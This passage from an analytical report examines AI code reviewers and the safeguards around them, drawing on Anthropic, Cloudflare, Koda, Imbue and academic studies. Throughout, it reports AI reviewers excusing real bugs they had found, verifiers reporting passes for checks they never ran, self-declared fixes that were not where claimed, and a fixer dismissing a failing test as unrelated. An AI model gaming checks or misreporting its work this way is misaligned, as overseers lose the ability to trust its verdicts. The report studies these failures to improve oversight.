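Most of these comparisons change several things at once. GPT-5.4 beats Qwen3.5-122B by 14 points on coding records, but the two differ in developer, training data and probably size. Gaps within a model family are smaller. Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters score 71.6%, 74.0% and 75.0%, and GPT-OSS gains about five points from a sixfold increase in size. Even these comparisons don't isolate size, since the largest Qwen model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time. In Zhu and colleagues' cross-model comparison, all the weak models are small and come from different developers than most of the strong ones, so the drop in verifiability could reflect how particular developers train their models to write.

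The models tested are also outdated. The strongest reviewers in RuVerBench were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, which developers had replaced by December 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Ning and colleagues used small models, including GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues' weak models are of a similar age. Current reviewers should make fewer plain mistakes, such as misreading a guard one line above, but it is less certain that their remaining mistakes are easier to notice.

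These studies do not include an experiment that gives a weaker and a stronger model from one family the same defective programs and the same tools, and records what each finds before it gives a verdict. Such an experiment would show whether the stronger model argues away a larger share of the defects that both have found. In the illustrative model, that share had to reach about 37% before the stronger reviewer lost its advantage on defective work, and none of the studies provides a comparable figure.

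## What teams running AI reviewers observed and added

Reviewers in working systems also dismiss their own correct findings. In March 2026 Anthropic described an AI evaluator that tests whole web applications written by another instance of its model Claude. The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also sends requests to the server and inspects the database. In early runs it would find real problems, "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal", and approve the work.

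Nobody had told this evaluator what to conclude, and it got its evidence by using the program, so this is one of the clearest reports of a reviewer with working tools reasoning its way to a wrong pass. It is still an anecdote, because Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. Two Anthropic staff members, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), give a slightly different account in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. They say the early versions found bugs and then put them off instead of requiring a fix.

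### Agreeing on the standard before the code exists

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes improving the evaluator by having it agree on a contract with the producer before each block of work. The producer proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator objects to anything missing or too vague, and the two exchange files until they agree. For a program for making video games, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

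Another criterion for the same program required that users be able to reorder animation frames. The evaluator tried this and got an error, because the server treated the word "reorder" in the request as a frame number. Anyone can check this finding by sending the same request. Prabaker says that a bug of this kind had passed the unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

A contract makes it harder for the evaluator to call a failure minor, since it has already agreed that the feature must work. However, the producer writes the first draft of the contract, and the two models could settle on an easy standard or both overlook the same requirement.

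Rajasekaran also set hard thresholds for the evaluator's scores on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The work fails if any one score is too low, so an attractive design can't make up for a broken feature. But the evaluator still assigns the scores, and if it dismisses a bug as minor, it can score functionality just above the threshold.

The remaining remedy was slow and manual. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions to correct these differences. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. His standard was whether the evaluator agreed with him, and he gives no error rate from before or after the changes.

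Some defects still got through, including small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly. In the finished game maker, a character that jumped onto a platform overlapped with it, and a wall too high to jump blocked one level. The evaluator seems to have missed most of these defects, which stricter grading can't fix.

The finished program was still far better than one a single agent built from the same request. The single agent took 20 minutes and $9, and its game didn't respond to the keyboard. The full system took six hours and $200, and Rajasekaran could play its game. The improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator, because the full system also spent more than 20 times as much and had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features.

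#### A stronger model on both sides

Rajasekaran began with Claude Opus 4.5 and later moved to Opus 4.6, which could build for more than two hours without dividing the work into blocks. He therefore had the evaluator inspect the application only after each full build. The evaluator remained useful on harder tasks but became an unnecessary expense on those the producer could now handle alone. When the system built a browser-based music studio, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on without capturing any sound. Its three inspections cost about $10 of the $125 total.

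This doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was less likely to excuse what it found. A reviewer becomes less valuable as the producer improves, even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. The stronger reviewer in the earlier illustrative model catches 72% of defective work and wrongly fails 13.6% of correct work. If half of 100 submissions are defective, it correctly fails 36 and wrongly fails about 7. If only 10 are defective, it correctly fails about 7 and wrongly fails about 12. A team that keeps the same reviewer while its producers improve may find that most of the fails are mistakes.

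### Rechecking ten announced fixes

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked at passes issued without a separate review. They run AITRAP, an online platform where 19 AI agents work on shared problems. A coordinating account announces repairs to the platform's code, often with the word "PASS". Lei and Lei found ten announcements that claimed a specific change to a specific file and applied three fixed rules to each.

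| Rule | Claims that met it |
|---|---|
| Someone modified the named file at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The named file contains the claimed protection | 6 of 10 |
| The announcement names both a file and a protection to look for | 8 of 10 |

Four of the eight announcements with enough detail to check failed the second rule. Lei and Lei conclude that nobody should trust a self-declared fix without mechanical verification.

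Their breakdown of the four failures is less alarming than that conclusion, because the protection existed somewhere in all four cases. In two, it was in a different file from the one named. In another, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search didn't cover. In the last, it was there after all, and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce their own fail verdict because they hadn't recorded the exact rule behind it. The timestamp rule is also odd, since an honest agent repairs the file before announcing the repair, and would fail the rule unless someone edited the file again.

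Lei and Lei point out that the ten claims were all the code claims on their platform, but ten are too few to estimate the rate on other platforms. The 95% confidence interval for the share that meet the second rule runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei were also checking their own system. They only read the code, so a protection that was present but didn't work would have passed. They disclose that one of them operates the announcing account, so it is unclear how far the announcements reflect an AI model's own judgment.

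The study shows why a mechanical check can still be wrong. Someone has to decide where to search and what counts as a match, and two of the four failures came from those decisions.

### Cloudflare's seven reviewers and their coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which some models look for defects and another decides what to do about them. Up to seven reviewers examine a change, each for one concern: code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, or the instruction file that coding agents use. The reviewers can read source files and search the codebase, and they label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

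A coordinator then merges duplicates and drops findings that it considers speculative, trivial or false. If it is unsure, it can read the source code. Cloudflare uses its most capable models for this role, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, because it considers the coordinator's job the hardest. The surviving findings determine the verdict:

| Findings that remain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
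| Other suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to the live service | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to the live service | Block the change |

Cloudflare says these rules favor approval. They resemble Sun and colleagues' fixed rule for computing a verdict, except that the coordinator decides which findings count. If a security reviewer found the cache key collision and marked it critical, the coordinator could still drop it as speculative.

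The reviewers' instructions could also lead the security reviewer to dismiss a real bug, because they tell it to ignore theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions. Cloudflare had good reason for such limits, since its first attempt produced imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling that was already there. But a colon in a customer's identifier is also an unlikely precondition, and it is enough to make two cache keys collide.

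The amount of scrutiny a change gets depends on its size. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets a single general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator. A one-line fix to the cache key would be reviewed this way unless its file path suggested it affected security.

This design does make overrides easier to measure. The reviewers hand over their findings before the coordinator judges them, so Cloudflare could take the findings that turned out to be correct and calculate what share of them the coordinator discarded. That share, which Cloudflare hasn't published, would be close to $o$ in the illustrative model.

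#### When people overrule the system

An engineer can write "break glass" in a comment to force an approval whatever the reviewers find. Engineers did this 288 times in the first 30 days, on 0.6% of changes. Cloudflare is proud of the low figure, but engineers can also get past a finding by replying to it. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either accepts it or argues back.

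That last rule puts the coordinator in much the same position as the reviewers in Drake Brown and colleagues' experiment, where a false note from an expert made Opus 4.7 abandon 38% of its correct verdicts. A developer who explains the objection gives the coordinator something to check, which should help, but developers also have an interest in getting their changes approved.

From March 10 to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. The median review took under four minutes, and the average cost was $1.19. The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own breakdown the code quality reviewer's share is almost 9% (6,460 of 74,898). We can't tell from the counts whether that reviewer finds more serious defects or exaggerates more.

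Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewers struggle with defects that depend on exact timing. They also can't confirm that every other system that relies on a changed interface has been updated. Read-only access is too narrow here because the evidence is outside what the reviewer can see.

### Telling a reviewer to run the command

The developers of Koda, an open-source coding agent, evidently expected their verifier to look for ways to avoid testing. In its prompt, they forbid it to change the project but allow it to run commands and write temporary scripts outside the project. They warn it that "reading is not verification" and describe two bad habits. The first is reading the code, describing a test without running it, and reporting a pass. The second is seeing that most things work and overlooking the rest.

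The prompt then lists excuses the verifier might use, such as "this is probably fine" or that the producer's tests already pass. If the verifier notices it is writing an explanation instead of running a command, it must stop and run the command. Each check in its report must include the exact command and its output, and a check without a command counts as skipped. A broken build or a failing test is an automatic fail.

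The prompt also tries to prevent wrong fails. Before failing the work, the verifier has to check whether other code already handles the problem, whether the behavior is deliberate, and whether anyone could fix it without breaking an agreement with outside users. The prompt says these questions mustn't become excuses, but a reviewer biased toward passing the work could easily use them that way. The question about outside users is the most doubtful, because the work can still be defective even if nobody can fix it without breaking such an agreement.

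Koda's verifier may return "partial" if something in the environment prevents a test, but if it is unsure, it must choose pass or fail. Koda also removes the verifier's editing tools, but the commands it runs could still change files, as with Claude Code's reviewer.

This is evidence of what the designers were worried about, but it doesn't show that the prompt works, since Koda's developers supply no results with it. It also isn't an independent observation of the two bad habits. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's source, posted as *source dump of claude code*, contains almost the same warnings, so one prompt probably derives from the other.

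A verifier that must include output in its report can still write down results from a check it never ran, because the verifier itself copies the output into the report. Sun and colleagues' software would catch this.

### A critic that checks the reviewer

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested whether a second model can keep the first one honest. A producer writes code and a reviewer comments on it. A critic can then challenge the comments, and the reviewer responds. None of them may edit the code during this exchange, which lasts at most five rounds. The producer revises the code once the review has settled.

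They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and compared this arrangement with simpler ones and with MARS, an existing method in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth model combines their reports. They tested on 105 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 100 real code changes from Kumar's SWE-PRBench, and the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. For the code changes, the F1 score measures how well the AI comments match those of human reviewers.

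| Method | Programming problems solved | Match with human comments | Software bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer alone | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Producer criticises and revises its own code | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, with an evidence rule | – | 0.533 | – |

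Neither one reviewer nor two helped the producer solve more programming problems. The reviewer and critic did best, but they solved only about five more problems than MARS. They also fixed 18 more software bugs than the producer did alone, but used about four and a half times as many tokens.

#### Agreement without evidence

The reviewer and critic came last on the code changes. Qiu and Gill read through cases and found what they call *false consensus*, in which two models agree without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic dropped the concern, and the review left out the defect. Someone who saw only the final report would think two models had checked the change and found nothing wrong.

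The opposite happened in another case. The reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative worries. The critic endorsed them all and added a speculation of its own. Three of the five resulting comments were unfounded by the benchmark's standard.

Their remedy was a rule about evidence, under which a confident reply is no longer enough. The critic must agree, cite code that contradicts a finding, or state a concern that it can't tie to particular code. In the last case, the reviewer must either cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes the bug and drop the finding. With this rule, the score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the best of the methods compared.

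The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on the same 100 changes they used to score it. A low score also doesn't always mean a bad comment, since the AI reviewer may notice something the human reviewers missed. Still, the example where the critic gave in fits Elasky and colleagues' result that nearly all of a critic's benefit came from its opening statement. In that example, letting the other side reply removed a correct finding.

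One of the software bugs was in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart erased some of its display settings. The producer alone and the MARS system both wrote code to restore the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic objected. The producer then changed the step that erased the settings, and its patch passed.

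One task was to add a single option for writing tables to the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the task, so the producer rewrote the reading code too and failed the hidden tests. A second model can thus endorse an invented requirement instead of rejecting it.

### Valid comments that led to worse code

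Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) examines the damage that can result when a model acts on another model's review. The AI company set up three agents that did not share a conversation. One wrote the code, another reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, dealt with the comments. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems with hidden tests.

In one task, Claude Opus correctly repaired how a web browser reads color values. The reviewer's only complaint was that the repair had no tests of its own, which was true. Claude Sonnet, as the fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding in the repaired code. It ran an existing test, which failed because of that rewrite. Sonnet dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the code.

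To see how often this happens, Imbue took 15 tasks on which the original code passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them. Six of the comments asked for more tests, and two pointed to possible errors. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 programs was worse. A single case gives only a rough idea of the rate. Across the wider experiment, the average score didn't change significantly, and some reviews clearly helped. In one task, four different fixer setups used the reviewer's comments to fix a nearly correct program.

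Comment length mattered more for the weaker fixer. In 64 trials over 16 tasks, Imbue compared short summaries with full comments, which included the reviewer's detailed reasoning.

| Fixer | Average lines changed, summary | Average lines changed, full comments | Most lines changed, summary | Most lines changed, full comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 9 | 11 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet | 19 | 46 | 160 | 343 |

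In the worst case, three valid comments concerned a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. With the summary, Sonnet dealt with all three in four lines, and the program still passed 16 of its 17 tests. With the full reasoning, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the program passed only 8 tests.

A detailed report lets a person check how the reviewer reached its verdict, but a weak fixer may respond to the same detail by redesigning the program. A team can avoid this by keeping the full report for people and giving the fixer only a summary.

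Imbue's own remedy was to soften one sentence in the fixer's instructions. Imbue had originally told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. In the softer versions, Imbue told it to fix them only when it was confident, or to skip anything it couldn't repair safely. Every softer version reduced Sonnet's unnecessary changes and prevented the most damaging ones, while Opus behaved much as before. A fixer that is allowed to skip issues can also ignore a real defect, but the reviewer's finding is already on record, so a person can follow up on anything the fixer skipped.

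### Where each safeguard acts

The safeguards constrain different parts of a review, and each leaves the model some room.

| Safeguard | Part of the review it constrains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contract written before the code (Anthropic) | Choosing requirements | Both models accept an easy or incomplete standard |
| List of things not to report (Cloudflare) | Choosing requirements | The reviewer dismisses an unlikely but real failure |
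| Command and output for every check (Koda) | Choosing and running checks | The check can't tell good work from bad |
| Code citation to settle a dispute (Qiu and Gill) | Interpreting evidence | The cited code doesn't settle the matter |
| Score thresholds (Anthropic) and severity rules (Cloudflare) | Weighing findings | The model adjusts the score or the severity |
| Mechanical recheck (Lei and Lei) | Confirming the verdict afterwards | The rule looks in the wrong place |
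| Permission to skip a comment (Imbue) | Revising the work | A real defect stays in the program |

Anthropic's evaluator found real problems with its checks but misjudged how serious they were, so a stricter ban on editing wouldn't have helped. The thresholds directly address how the evaluator weighs problems, and the contract helps indirectly because the evaluator can no longer dismiss a problem as "minor".

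In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a rule to cite evidence did more harm than good, but it still allowed Sonnet to defer to the expert. Qiu and Gill's reviewer must keep or drop a finding based on the code it cites. This difference suggests that citing evidence helps keep a verdict honest only if the rules require the verdict to follow from that evidence, though nobody has compared the two versions on the same tasks.

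Few of these safeguards have been tested for whether they keep a verdict honest. Qiu and Gill measured finished programs and resemblance to human comments, and Imbue measured what happened to the code after the review. Brown and colleagues' guard instruction has better direct evidence than anything in the table, but it addresses only hints from outside.

### What production figures leave open

Companies can easily count how often a reviewer passes or fails work, but to measure how often it is right, they need to know which work was defective. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a judge that compares each change with the original request. The judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the producer corrects its course in half of those. Spotify had not tested the judge's accuracy at the time.

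Both accurate and inaccurate judges could veto a quarter of sessions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sessions are defective, and the judge vetoes 240 of them along with 10 good ones. Then 4% of its 250 vetoes are wrong. If only 100 sessions are defective, and the judge vetoes 50 of them along with 200 good ones, it still makes 250 vetoes, but 80% are wrong. The producer's corrections don't show whether the vetoes were right, because a producer can also change good work to satisfy a mistaken judge.

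Outcomes after release are more informative, but only if the comparison is fair. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. For most automated changes, a language model must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, and a change with any sign of risk goes to a person. Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents one fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reversed them one third as often.

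However, RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. Before the language model sees most of them, a separate statistical model has scored their risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes, by this score, include 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate among the riskiest 10% is then higher than among the rest by a factor of

$$\frac{0.60 / 0.10}{0.40 / 0.90} = 13.5.$$

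Sorting changes by risk would therefore produce a large gap in incidents even if the language model approved everything it saw. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. They also note that engineers may fix a defect without recording an incident, and may reverse a harmless change as a precaution.

OpenAI's count of how often authors act on its deployed reviewer's comments similarly leaves out defects that the reviewer missed or dismissed, because those produce no comment.

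A team could learn more by rechecking a random sample of the work its reviewer passed. If it rechecks 300 changes and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the reviewer's passes are wrong. The recheck must catch what the reviewer missed, so running the same model again isn't enough. If the team does find defects, it can use the reviewer's logs to tell whether the reviewer missed them or saw them and passed the work anyway.
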